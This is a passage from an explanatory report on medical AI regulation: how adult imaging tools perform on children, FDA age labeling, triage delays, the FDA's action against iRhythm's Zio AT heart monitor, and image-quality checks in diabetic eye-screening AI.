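A later study of Lunit Insight shows that a high overall AUC can hide poor detection in the youngest children. Across all the children, the AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 for each of four findings. But at the threshold used for adults, the program detected only half of the collapsed lungs in children aged 2 or younger. Lowering the threshold raised that share to 60%.

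Two studies were exceptions and found little or no loss of performance. A program that outlines organs in the head and neck for radiotherapy worked about as well in 26 children as in adults when the patient lay in a standard position, but it failed in both groups when the patient lay face down or rotated. The other study tested the thyroid program in the last row of the table on 128 young patients in South Korea and the United States. Their average age was 15.5, so the study is weak evidence about small children. A different thyroid program had the same sensitivity in young patients as in adults, but its specificity was 36% in young patients, compared with 52% in adults.

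Several of the adult figures come from the maker or from earlier studies at other hospitals. Most imaging AI does somewhat worse at a new hospital even among adults, as Laborie and colleagues acknowledge, so age cannot explain the whole drop in every study. Stronger evidence that age matters comes from several studies in which the same program did worse the younger the children were. Half of the 16 groups came from a single hospital. All of the studies used stored images, so they measured errors that could harm a child, but not whether any child was harmed.

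Training on children's images restored much of the lost performance. Retraining the abdominal program raised its Dice scores for the adrenal glands by 47–66%. But a hospital usually cannot retrain a commercial product and can at most adjust its threshold.

### What labels reveal about age

A hospital that wants to know whether a tool suits a child would normally start with the label, and several teams have counted how often labels provide this information. The lowest figure comes from a 2025 review by Kelly and colleagues, cited by Laborie and colleagues, which found that 4 of 213 regulated radiology products were clearly labeled for pediatric use.

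Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024) found a much higher number in *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. They read the FDA's documents for 876 devices that had reached the market by March 2024. Of these, 149 (17%) were labeled for use in children, 292 were explicitly for adults only, and 435 had labels that did not mention children.

Most of the gap between 2% and 17% seems to come from different definitions of a pediatric label. In *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that, among about 950 devices, 42 had labels that gave specific ages under 18 and 102 had labels that mentioned only "all ages" or "adult and pediatric" patients. The total of 144 is close to the 149 in the earlier count. In radiology alone, 18 of 723 devices (2.5%) gave specific ages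 under 18, close to Kelly's 2%. Nearly 60% of the labels gave no age.

A pediatric label also does not guarantee that a device was validated on children. Brewster and colleagues counted 149 devices labeled for children. Documents showed that the maker had included children in its validation data for 28 of them and had validated only on adults for 22. For the other 99, the documents did not settle the question. Among the 50 devices with an answer, 44% had been validated only on adults.

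Brewster and colleagues counted 28 devices whose makers reported validating them on children. A headline in Becker's Hospital Review, *Only 20% of AI devices for children used pediatric data to train*, refers to training instead. Makers of some of the 99 may have included children without reporting it.

Nelson, Zeng and colleagues (2023), some of whom work at the FDA, describe the system more favorably in *The Need for Informed Use of AI-Enabled Devices in Pediatric Patients*, writing that a device indicated for adults and children has been tested and proven in both. This is hard to reconcile with the 22 devices validated on adults alone. One possible explanation is that the FDA counts anyone under 22 as a pediatric patient when it reviews devices, while Brewster and colleagues drew the line at 18. A maker could meet the agency's definition by testing on 20-year-olds. Zapotoczny and colleagues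 add that the FDA has no separate legal standard of evidence for pediatric devices, so reviewers decide case by case.

Nelson and colleagues use the example of "Doctor X", who wants to use a chest X-ray tool on children, to show how much work a careful doctor might have to do. The public FDA summary lists adult and pediatric patients without an age range, and the user manual gives no more detail. The doctor has to contact the manufacturer to learn that the youngest patient in the test was 12. Doctor X often sees much younger children and decides to be more cautious with the tool's results for them.

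Federal rules do not require makers to publish this information in any standard form. Drug labeling regulations address children, but device labeling regulations give no instructions about age. As a result, a doctor often cannot tell whether using a tool on a child is off-label.

### Children who wait behind adults

Excluding children from an AI tool avoids its errors on their scans but can still harm them if the tool changes the radiologist's reading order. For example, if a hospital runs brain-bleed triage only on adults, as the label requires, flagged adults move to the front of the list and every child's scan waits behind them, even if the child has a brain bleed.

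The size of the delay depends on how busy the radiologist is. Suppose that one radiologist spends 10 minutes on each scan, that scans arrive at random, and that reading takes up 90% of the radiologist's time. If the radiologist reads the scans in order of arrival, each waits 45 minutes on average. Now suppose the hospital turns on triage and flagged adult scans take up 20% of the radiologist's time. Queueing theory gives the new average waits:

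flagged scan = *R* / (1 − *f*)

unflagged scan = *R* / ((1 − *f*) × (1 − *u*))

Here *R* is the average time until the radiologist finishes the scan already on the screen (4.5 minutes), *f* is the share of the radiologist's time spent on flagged scans (0.2), and *u* is the share spent reading any scan (0.9). An adult with a flagged bleed now waits about 6 minutes. A child with the same bleed waits about 56 minutes, 11 minutes longer than before triage.

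False alarms cause part of that delay. If one adult scan in ten shows a bleed and the tool has 90% sensitivity and specificity, half of the adults moved ahead of the child have no bleed.

The FDA reasoned that a patient missed by the first stroke-alert tool is no worse off than under standard care. That holds when software only sends an extra message to a specialist, but not when it reorders a shared list, because moving one scan up moves others down.

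Running the tool on children does not solve the problem if it works poorly on them. The ACR warned in a 2022 memorandum that triage tools trained on adults could push important findings in children down the list and delay their care. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated a similar problem using the flow of X-rays at a university hospital. Scans that the AI wrongly rated as normal went to the end of the list and could wait dangerously long, so the team also examined a way to counteract these delays.

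Staff may also misread the absence of a flag, as some stroke teams do. Sammer reports that at least a couple of times, staff at hospitals that ran AI triage only on adults took the missing flag on a child's scan to mean that the AI had found nothing, when the software had never analyzed the scan.

Laborie and colleagues found no original study of adult triage tools in children, so it is unknown how often children wait longer in practice. Doctors worried about a child can phone the radiologist or mark the scan as urgent, which the calculation leaves out. Sammer advises checking whether reading times for children have changed since the hospital began using the tool. A hospital could also put children's scans in the priority group automatically, which would delay adults only slightly if it scans few children, or set a maximum wait for every scan.

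### A standard line about age

The ACR's campaign on AI for children, Image IntelliGently, wants makers to print a visible, standard line on every FDA-labeled device. As ACR's *Pediatric Radiology AI Resources* sets out, the line would give the ages of the people in the tests and the ages for which the device is suitable, with a warning if the FDA has not cleared it for children. For Doctor X's tool it might read:

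> Tested on patients aged 12 and older. For use on patients aged 12 and older. Not cleared for children under 12.

This would have saved the doctor from searching three sources. It would also reveal the 22 devices that were labeled for children but tested in adults, because the first two sentences would contradict each other. Zapotoczny and colleagues propose that the FDA store ages in structured data fields and require makers of "all ages" devices to report how the devices perform in children, or at least justify not reporting it.

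*AI implementation in pediatric radiology for patient safety*, a joint statement from six radiology societies (Shelmerdine, Naidoo and colleagues, 2025), suggests safety ratings for children, modeled on the age ratings for films and video games, to show which tools need closer oversight. A rating is quicker to read than a list of ages, but someone must decide what evidence each rating requires, and most tools have little evidence to assess.

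Like the label on the stroke software, this line would mainly reach the person who chooses or configures the tool, not the doctor who receives a result at night. But if makers published age limits in machine-readable form, hospital systems could check them against the patient's date of birth and stop sending the tool scans of patients outside those limits. The screen could then show "Not analyzed: this tool is for patients aged 12 and older", so that nobody mistook the missing flag for a normal result.

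### Strict limits or supervised off-label use

A hard age limit would also block uses that help children. AI that improves image quality has cut the radiation dose of children's CT scans by about a third to two-thirds while keeping the images good enough for diagnosis, according to research summarized in AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging*. Faster MRI could mean fewer children need sedation. But the same article reports that an adult tool for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays had a sensitivity as low as 19% in children, so a rule would have to distinguish between adult tools to keep the benefits and prevent such failures.

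Supporters of strict limits put the burden of proof on those who want to use adult AI on children. The ACR holds that AI for children should be designed for them and shown to work in them. The children for whom the AI's failures are worst cannot describe their symptoms. A doctor who tries an adult drug on a child can often watch how the child responds, but gets no such feedback when the AI misses a nodule.

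The case for allowing some off-label use is that child-specific products may take a long time to arrive. Children have fewer scans than adults and many of their diseases are rare, so companies expect to earn less from products for them. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that only seven of 372 companies had applied to extend an existing device's label to children. Whitney and colleagues argue that off-label use of imaging AI can be medically and ethically problematic, but that a complete ban would forfeit some benefits. They compare three models of ethical responsibility and favor one in which developers, hospitals, clinicians, and patients or their representatives share the job of preventing harm.

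Opinion among clinicians and patients appears divided too. Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, asked 42 people in a British pilot survey whether professionals should use AI only for the purpose it was designed for. Patients and health professionals were the two largest groups. Some respondents thought this restriction would stifle innovation and pointed out that doctors already prescribe diabetes drugs for weight loss. Others wanted no off-label use, because the designed use is the one evaluators are most likely to have checked. The survey was small and not representative, and it asked about AI in general rather than about children.

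The two sides propose different safeguards, though some overlap.

| | Strict limits | Supervised off-label use |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Maker tests the tool on children; label gives ages and a warning | Hospital gets ethical approval and tests the tool on its own young patients |
| During use | Hospital keeps the tool within its labeled ages | Hospital monitors results by age group and reports errors |
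| Who answers for it | Mainly the maker and the regulator | Maker, hospital, clinician and family together |

Both sides want the tool tested on children first, and they disagree mainly over who must produce the evidence. ACR (2023) suggests assessing existing adult tools in groups of children before any use on them, so it does not insist that every tool be built from scratch. Shelmerdine and colleagues recommend a "silent trial", in which the software runs on children's scans while clinicians work without seeing its results. They also want a committee that includes clinicians and managers to decide how accurate the software must be, and they would keep AI out of child-abuse investigations altogether.

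Hospital testing works less well for the youngest children, who need it most. Suppose a general hospital collects X-rays of ten infants with a collapsed lung, and the software flags five. The true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. The hospital could not tell whether the tool was useless or fairly good, and it might take years to find ten more cases. Laborie and colleagues therefore call for hospitals to pool their results in children in registries. They also want rules on when off-label use is acceptable and how much validation it requires.

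For Lunit's chest X-ray program, such a rule might allow a trial in children over 2, with the heart-size assessment switched off, and have radiologists read infants' scans without the program. The evidence from 2,273 images would support these limits. An "adult and pediatric" label would allow more than this and an "adults only" label would allow less, so a hospital could not have learned the limits from either one.

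## A heart monitor marketed for patients its clearance did not cover

Adult imaging tools often reach children because their labels do not mention age. The Zio AT, a wearable heart monitor from the San Francisco company iRhythm, had a written limit on which patients it was for, but the company advertised it for patients outside that limit.

The Zio AT is a patch that records the heart's electrical activity for up to 14 days to catch *arrhythmias*, abnormal heart rhythms that often come and go. According to iRhythm's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), a wireless gateway transmits an event when the system detects a possible arrhythmia or the patient presses a button. Technicians notify the doctor if the event meets criteria the doctor chose in advance. After the patient returns the patch, software and technicians produce a report on the whole recording.

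The final report can support a diagnosis days or weeks later, but the alerts matter more when a patient may need help the same day. The company's dispute with the FDA was mainly about how far doctors could rely on the alerts.

### What the FDA cleared and what iRhythm advertised

The FDA cleared the system in 2017, according to MassDevice. In a warning letter dated May 25, 2023 (*iRhythm Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 643474*), the agency described the cleared indications and its objections to the marketing. Its evidence included iRhythm's website and a company document called "Zio AT Notification Criteria".

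| | Clearance, as the FDA interpreted it | Marketing the FDA objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults who are not in critical care | "High-risk patients" |
| Speed | For patients who do not need real-time monitoring | "Near real-time monitoring", with notifications "immediately" |
| Type of device | Long-term monitoring of arrhythmia events | "Mobile cardiac telemetry monitor" |

The indications were less clear than the FDA's interpretation of them. They excluded "critical care patients" but did not mention high-risk patients or real-time monitoring. They also included people who had fainted, which can be a sign of a dangerous arrhythmia. A cardiologist could reasonably have thought that they covered a high-risk patient living at home. The FDA based its interpretation on speed, writing that the system's reports did not arrive fast enough for life-threatening arrhythmias.

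High-risk patients are more likely to have such an arrhythmia and to need treatment quickly. The FDA therefore treated them as a new patient population, and iRhythm needed a new 510(k) clearance to cover them. The company offered to remove "high-risk" and to replace "near real-time monitoring" with "near real time cardiac event monitoring". The FDA rejected the new phrase because it still implied timely warning of life-threatening events.

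Doctors may prescribe a device off-label, but a company's promotion is evidence of how it intends the device to be used. This gave the FDA two grounds for action. First, by advertising a new use, iRhythm was selling a device without the clearance that use required, however cautious the original indications were. Second, a prescription device's label must tell doctors how to use it safely for every purpose its maker advertises, so once iRhythm advertised rapid alerts for high-risk patients, its label had to explain when those alerts would stop.

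### Why the alerts stopped

The Zio AT could transmit at most 100 patient-triggered events and 500 system-detected events. After it reached either limit, it sent no more events of that type. It kept recording, so the doctor would see the later events in the final report.

Over 14 days, 500 transmissions come to about 36 a day. A patient whose monitor detected ten events an hour would use up all 500 in 50 hours and spend almost 12 days without automatic alerts. The cap therefore affected people with frequent arrhythmias first. iRhythm had designed the system to reach the cap only rarely, but the FDA concluded from customer complaints that patients were reaching it more often than expected.

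Neither patients nor doctors had a clear way to know that the alerts had stopped. The patient manual said that a patch and gateway working normally "do not flash or make noise", and they gave no signal when the cap was reached either. Doctors received a small alert on a report when a device was near or at the limit, but the FDA found no explanation of what it meant or what to do next. The label did not mention the cap. As with the stroke software, a doctor could mistake the lack of an alert for a sign that nothing was wrong.

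If a patient's registration was incomplete, the system collected the recording but nobody could read it, so some data never reached doctors during the monitoring period. FDA (2022), the list of findings inspectors gave iRhythm after visiting its plant in Cypress, California, describes 39 such cases. In some, the company held reports until it had billing or insurance information, even though it could already match the data to a patient. iRhythm had known about this problem since at least 2017.

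In its annual report, the company cites research in which its neural network matched or exceeded cardiologists at detecting 12 types of arrhythmia. The software's accuracy on a complete recording has no bearing on either failure, because a doctor can't act on an arrhythmia that the patch hasn't transmitted, even if the software would identify it correctly.

### What happened to patients

The inspectors counted 28 complaints since June 2019 about episodes that warranted notifying a doctor but that the system did not report during wear because of the cap. The episodes included complete heart block, long pauses in the heartbeat and ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm in the heart's lower chambers that can be fatal.

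Two of the complaints concerned patients who died in 2021 or earlier. In one case, the doctor received the notification eight days after the patient's final arrhythmias, despite having asked iRhythm to report such events "Immediately". The other patient had complete heart block and then asystole, in which the heart stops beating. A third patient lost consciousness during 32 minutes of ventricular tachycardia and went to the hospital. The customer complained that the system took a week to report the episode.

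These documents do not establish that the missing alerts caused the deaths. The inspectors called the Zio AT a contributing factor in the first death, but the observations on their form are not the agency's final determination. The FDA's later letter describes patients who died while using the system, and the legal test for reporting a death is only that a device "may have caused or contributed" to it. The first patient's arrhythmias included ventricular fibrillation, which usually kills within minutes unless someone restarts the heart with a defibrillator, so even a prompt call to the doctor might have come too late. The 28 complaints can't be converted to a rate because neither document gives the number of patients who wore the monitor.

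The FDA learned of both deaths late. Companies have 30 days to report a death that a device may have contributed to. iRhythm received both complaints on October 25, 2021, but its reports reached the agency 11 and 13 months later. After the inspection, the company went back through 999,328 complaints and filed 13 reports as a result. The FDA replied that the review had still missed two reportable malfunctions.

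iRhythm had also underestimated a risk in its own safety review. According to the FDA, it made an arithmetic mistake when assessing the registration problem and rated the risk "Low" when the correct figure would have made it "Medium".

### The company's reply and corrections

iRhythm argued that the cap was a design limitation, not a defect, and declined to add a visual signal to the device. It told the FDA that it notified doctors when a patient was approaching the limit and offered a replacement patch. If it couldn't reach the doctor, it proposed to send the patient a new one directly. The FDA found this inadequate because doctors needed to understand the cap before a patient reached it, and because a patient who received a second patch would still have no information about the cap or what to do with the new patch.

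On September 1, 2022, less than three weeks after the inspection ended, iRhythm began a recall to tell doctors that monitoring could not start until registration was complete. The recall changed the monitor's manual and information pamphlet, and the product stayed on sale. The FDA listed both the registration delay and the 100 and 500 limits as reasons for the recall. It rated the recall Class II, the middle of its three levels of severity.

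When the warning letter arrived, iRhythm said it took the matter very seriously and pointed out that the letter did not directly restrict production or require it to withdraw a product, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRhythm Receives FDA Warning Letter After Inspection* (2023). MedTech Dive reported that analysts who had spoken to management expected customers to keep using the Zio AT as before.

The FDA had also objected that iRhythm changed the device after clearance without a new 510(k), altering the hardware and, in September 2019, adjusting a detection algorithm. The company maintained that the adjustment would not significantly affect any clinical outcome. The FDA answered that a changed algorithm might miss arrhythmias and that iRhythm needed data from patients to show otherwise. MedTech Dive reported that in October 2024 the agency cleared earlier design changes through the first of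 two applications connected with the company's corrections. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records a further clearance on May 29, 2026, for the ZEUS Platform, the software that analyzes the recordings.

The Zio AT labeling that iRhythm cites in its annual report for 2025 is more specific than the 2017 indications. It still excludes critical care patients, and it now also excludes patients whose symptomatic episodes could put them in immediate danger and those who need real-time or in-patient monitoring. iRhythm still sells the service as mobile cardiac telemetry, one of the terms the FDA objected to, but describes it as typically for patients whom doctors do not suspect of having life-threatening arrhythmias.

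A warning on the order form would reach doctors at the moment they rely on the alerts. Next to the option "Immediately", it might read:

> The monitor sends at most 500 automatic alerts. After that, you will learn of events only from the final report, unless the patient gets a new patch.

The doctor whose patient's notification came eight days late had filled in such a form. A light on the gateway would also help, because it would prompt the patient to call when the alerts stopped, even if the doctor had forgotten the warning.

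### Lawsuits and the position in 2026

Investors sued iRhythm in February 2024 over its statements about the Zio AT. In June 2025 the judge allowed claims about the monitor's timeliness, accuracy and suitability for high-risk patients, but dismissed those about the company calling it a mobile cardiac telemetry device. iRhythm has agreed to pay $45 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of (I) Pendency of Class Action and Proposed Settlement*. The judge gave preliminary approval in July 2026 and set a final hearing for November 5. iRhythm denies wrongdoing. It had argued that prescribing doctors understood the transmission limits and that it had disclosed them publicly by November 2022, which was more than three years after the earliest of the 28 complaints.

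The settlement is about 5% of the revenue iRhythm expects for 2026, and it compensates shareholders, not patients.

The Justice Department's inquiries began before the FDA's inspection. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in iRhythm's accounts for 2025, lists a grand jury subpoena from March 2021 about the company's products and its communications with the FDA. The company and the department have since disputed whether iRhythm must hand over documents it considers privileged. In December 2025 the department also demanded information about the Zio AT and claims for reimbursement. Such an inquiry could cost more than the FDA's letter, because the government has treated off-label promotion as grounds for suits under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages plus at least $14,308 per claim. The department has not announced charges over the Zio AT.

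iRhythm still sells the monitor. Its planned successor, the Zio MCT, has been slow to arrive: iRhythm announced in October 2025 that it had submitted the product to the FDA, but a year later it expected to file in 2027. Lincoln (2026), in *What iRhythm Technologies (IRTC) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, reports that the company is giving priority to a telemetry product it acquired with the firm VitalConnect in October 2026. Zio AT revenue was roughly flat in that year's third quarter. The chief executive said existing customers were stable and blamed the slowdown on new ones waiting for the VitalConnect product.

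### What enforcement achieved

The inspection and letter led iRhythm to disclose the cap, narrow its stated patient group and submit its design changes for review. The FDA can threaten a company with product seizure, a court injunction or fines in a warning letter, but it cannot compel such changes through a letter to doctors, like the one about stroke software.

The process was slow, however. More than three years passed between the first of the 28 complaints and the inspection, and the letter came nine months later. The first clearance of the design changes took another 17 months. Inspectors found further problems at two iRhythm sites in 2024, including a disagreement over whether skin irritation had to be reported, according to BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'Irhythm Technologies Inc.'*. In late 2025 the corrections were still under way and an outside audit was in progress, according to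 *iRhythm at Wolfe Research*. It is also unclear whether fewer high-risk patients now wear the Zio AT, because sales figures do not show who the patients are.

The FDA can't send many warning letters. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) counts 14, across all types of medical devices, that the agency issued in the first quarter of 2026 and had posted by mid-May. In this case, inspectors found the cap by reading complaints in the company's files, which an outside doctor could not have read.

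### Software with no clearance to exceed

The FDA's case against iRhythm depended on comparing the company's advertising with the monitor's cleared indications. Software that never goes through device review has no cleared use to compare its advertising with. When Epic promoted its Deterioration Index for patients with COVID-19 in 2020, it was not departing from any clearance, so it did not need a new one. Epic also had no duty under the device rules to report deaths or keep complaint files for inspectors to read.

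A company can also stay outside most device rules by changing its product or its claims. Reuter (2026), in *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature*, reports that the agency withdrew its letter to Whoop, a fitness wearable maker, after the company changed the feature to meet the requirements for wellness devices. That may be the right result for a consumer product, but for hospital software it means that the FDA's power to act on a misleading claim depends on whether the product counts as a regulated device, even if the risk to patients is the same.

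General laws against fraud and deceptive advertising still apply to unregulated software, and investors can sue any listed company that misleads them. But these laws do not require a maker to state which patients its software is for, so a court would first have to work out what the company had promised.

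## Eye-screening AI whose limits are built into its use

The Zio AT's indications excluded some patients, but the monitor could not detect whether its wearer was one of them. Software can enforce some of its own limits by returning no result when an input falls outside them. AI that screens for diabetic eye disease has done this since 2018, and studies in four countries have measured how often it rejects patients' photographs.

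High blood sugar can damage the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. This damage, called *diabetic retinopathy*, can lead to blindness. Treatment works best when doctors find the damage early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get eye exams as often as guidelines recommend. Screening with a camera and a program in a family doctor's office could reach people who never see an eye specialist.

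### What the FDA authorized in 2018

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which its maker now sells as LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. It was the first AI device to give a screening result without a clinician also reading the image. Stroke software could rely on a written limit because a radiologist still read every scan, but nobody would check IDx-DR's result, so more depended on what happened before the program ran.

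The decision summary, reproduced in full in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, restricts the program to adults with diagnosed diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to photographs from one camera, the Topcon NW400. The agency's announcement, FDA (2018), also excludes people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss, and anyone who has had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. It excludes pregnant women because retinopathy can progress very rapidly in pregnancy.

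A clinic worker takes two photographs of each eye. Within seconds, a separate quality algorithm checks whether they show the right part of the retina and whether the focus, color and exposure are good enough. After three failed attempts, the software recommends drops that widen the pupils, and the worker can try three more times. If the photographs are still too poor, the software gives no result, and the label's instructions are to retest the patient at once or refer them to an eye specialist.

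*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested this whole arrangement on 900 people at 10 American primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the cameras after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same patients' eyes, which a specialist reading center graded without seeing the software's results.

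The software looked for more than mild retinopathy or swelling at the center of the retina (*macular edema*). Of the 819 participants with complete results, 198 had one or both. The software flagged 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. Both figures beat the targets the researchers had set in advance, 85% and 82.5%. An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the trial's lower sensitivity partly to photographs taken by beginners and a stricter reference standard.

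For 33 people, or 4% of those the reading center could grade, the software gave no result after all the attempts. Ten of them had the disease. If the software had been built to report "negative" whenever it found no signs of disease, some of the ten might have wrongly been told they didn't have it. A clinic that followed the label would have sent all ten to a specialist.

The software enforces only some of its written limits. The FDA's summary describes an automatic check of the photographs, but no such check of the patient's age, diagnosis or pregnancy, or of the camera model.

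| Limit | Who or what applies it |
|---|---|
| Adult with diabetes and no earlier retinopathy diagnosis | Clinic staff |
| No pregnancy, eye symptoms or earlier eye treatment | Clinic staff, by asking the patient |
| Topcon NW400 camera | The clinic, when it connects the camera |
| Trained operator | The maker's training program |
| Four usable photographs | The software |
| No use for other eye diseases | The doctor who explains the result |

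The last limit matters because a negative result is easy to mistake for a healthy eye. In the trial, the software did not flag six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 people with signs that can indicate macular degeneration. It was not designed to detect either disease, and the label warns that it does not screen for glaucoma. The result helps a little by including the next step, which is either to see an eye care professional or to be screened again in 12 months.

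The named camera has limited changes to the product. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study the maker ran at eight primary care sites in 2023, when it wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera that takes one photograph per eye. According to Innolitics, the competing AEYE-DS has the same patient limits, and its 2022 clearance named the same Topcon camera. The maker of AEYE-DS has since reported three prospective studies with more than 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026).

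### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists, half of them in Bangkok. Google brought its eye-screening system to the country through a partnership with the Ministry of Public Health. It had trained the system mainly on photographs from an American collection and Indian hospitals. The partners tested it on local patients before using it in clinics.

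Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, ran the system on stored photographs of 7,517 patients from all 13 of Thailand's health regions. It detected 97% of the photographs with moderate or worse retinopathy, compared with 74% for the nurses, technicians and ophthalmologists who normally graded them. Its specificity was 96%, compared with 98% for the graders. Specialists had mainly reviewed the cases on which the system and the graders disagreed, which can make both seem more accurate than they are. After correcting for this, the team estimated sensitivity at 86% for the system and 61% for the graders.

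The test left out 4,595 of 29,943 photographs (15%) because the software, the local grader or both judged them unreadable. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues warned that this might have inflated the software's performance. A clinic can't leave out patients whose photographs are poor, and the test did not cover what would happen to them.

Google's researchers then spent eight months visiting 11 clinics in two provinces. Before the software arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that results typically came back one to two weeks later. The software could give an answer while the patient was still there. Some nurses hoped to use it to back up their own readings, which doctors often dismissed.

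In practice, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that staff told patients with rejected images to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who could not easily take time off work or had no car. Slow internet connections also caused delays. At one clinic, where people had been waiting since 6 a.m., staff could screen only 10 patients in the first two hours.

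Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing it. A new photograph can capture detail that the first one missed, but editing can't, so it could get a poor image past the check without making the result any safer. Staff have a reason to work around a check if it often sends patients away needlessly.

The team changed the procedure for patients with unreadable images instead of loosening the check. Originally, all of these patients were sent to an ophthalmologist. Under the new rules, eye specialists first reviewed the image alongside the patient's medical records to decide whether the trip was necessary, according to Beede (2020), *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

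Two years later, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported prospective results for 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. For retinopathy that threatened vision, the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. Retina specialists who reviewed every image as a safeguard had a sensitivity of 84.8% and about the same specificity. The study excluded patients with an earlier diagnosis of severe disease or earlier laser treatment, much as IDx-DR's label does.

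Staff referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for disease, unreadable images or poor vision. An accompanying comment, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), points out that specialists may not have room for the patients such a program refers. In that case, a needless referral wastes the patient's trip and takes an appointment from someone else.

### How often the checks reject patients

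The Thai rejection rate was not unusual. Later studies of eye-screening AI show how much the rate depends on the program's threshold, the use of eye drops and the patients' age.

| Setting | Software | Rejected as unreadable | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trial, drops if needed | IDx-DR | 4% of patients | 30% of those rejected had the disease |
| Thai clinics | Google | More than 20% of images | Nurses thought some rejections needless |
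| Indian hospitals and clinics, drops if needed | Google | 20.9% of images | Specialists rejected 13.1% |
| German diabetes center, no drops | IDx-DR | 25.5% of patients | 5.7% more had no image at all |
| Indian community health center | A program called AI-3 | 0.6% of eyes | Human graders rejected 7.3% |

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates Google's system, which had by then screened more than 600,000 people in the country. Specialists regraded a random sample of 4,537 images. The software had rejected 947 of these as unreadable, while the specialists rejected 596. The software therefore rejected at least 351 images that the specialists could read, about 9% of all those they could read.

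On the images it accepted, the system gave no patient with severe retinopathy a false all-clear. It rated four severe cases as moderate, but moderate cases also go to a specialist. Google had set the quality threshold high to protect this accuracy. If the sample is representative, roughly 125,000 people had an image rejected, compared with about 22,200 whom the researchers estimate the program referred with severe disease. The software rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. Brant and colleagues suggest that clouding of the eye and pupils that do not fully widen may explain the difference.

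The German study, *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025), tested IDx-DR and RetCAD on 1,716 patients without using eye drops. IDx-DR rejects images of poor quality, while RetCAD marks them but still scores them. The researchers assumed that every patient without a usable result would go to an ophthalmologist. On that assumption, IDx-DR would have missed two patients with severe retinopathy and RetCAD 13, but IDx-DR would have referred 900 patients and RetCAD 369.

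Lowering the referral threshold was another way to avoid missed cases, besides rejecting images. When the team did this with RetCAD, it too missed only two severe cases, with 766 referrals. The team had chosen the threshold using the same patients, so that threshold may work less well elsewhere. IDx-DR was also used without the drops that its American procedure allows. In the American trial, 23.6% of participants needed drops before the software gave a result, close to the 25.5% rejected in Germany.

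A quality check can also be too lax. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a program tested at a community health center in Moga, India. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes unreadable, often because of cataracts, but the program gave results for 46 of those 50. A hospital that judged quality checks by how rarely they inconvenienced staff would have preferred this one to a stricter check. The program also found only 26.5% of the eyes with macular edema, though poor photographs may not be the main reason.

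### Four checks before a result

Makers of other clinical AI could combine the same kind of image check with checks of the patient and the equipment. Checking the health record first can stop an unsuitable test before anyone takes a photograph, and may save the patient a trip, which an image check can't do.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Age and diagnosis, from the health record | A child; a patient without the required diagnosis | Anything missing from the record, such as new symptoms or treatment at another hospital |
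| Equipment, from the image file | A camera or scanner the maker did not test | Bad lighting, wrong settings, a dirty lens |
| Image quality | Blur, darkness, missing parts of the picture | A sharp image of an unsuitable patient |
| Likeness to the training data | Unusual images, including ones nobody anticipated | Patients who are unusual in ways the image does not show |

The record check is simple and would address much of the problem of adult software being used on children's scans. It should raise few false alarms, since birth dates are usually right, but it enforces the label's limit even when the tool would have worked. IDx-DR's minimum age of 22, for example, excludes a 21-year-old whose eyes are unlikely to differ much from a 22-year-old's. The check can also fail when the record is wrong or incomplete. A patient may not yet have told the clinic that she is pregnant, so staff still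 need to ask.

The equipment check is possible because image files often record which machine made them. The files in the Indian study included the camera model, along with the patient's age, sex and clinic. But a strict list of permitted cameras would block some that work well. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists at least seven models in use in Thailand's national program, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. Google's system performed well on images from that program. A maker could add cameras to the list as it tests them.

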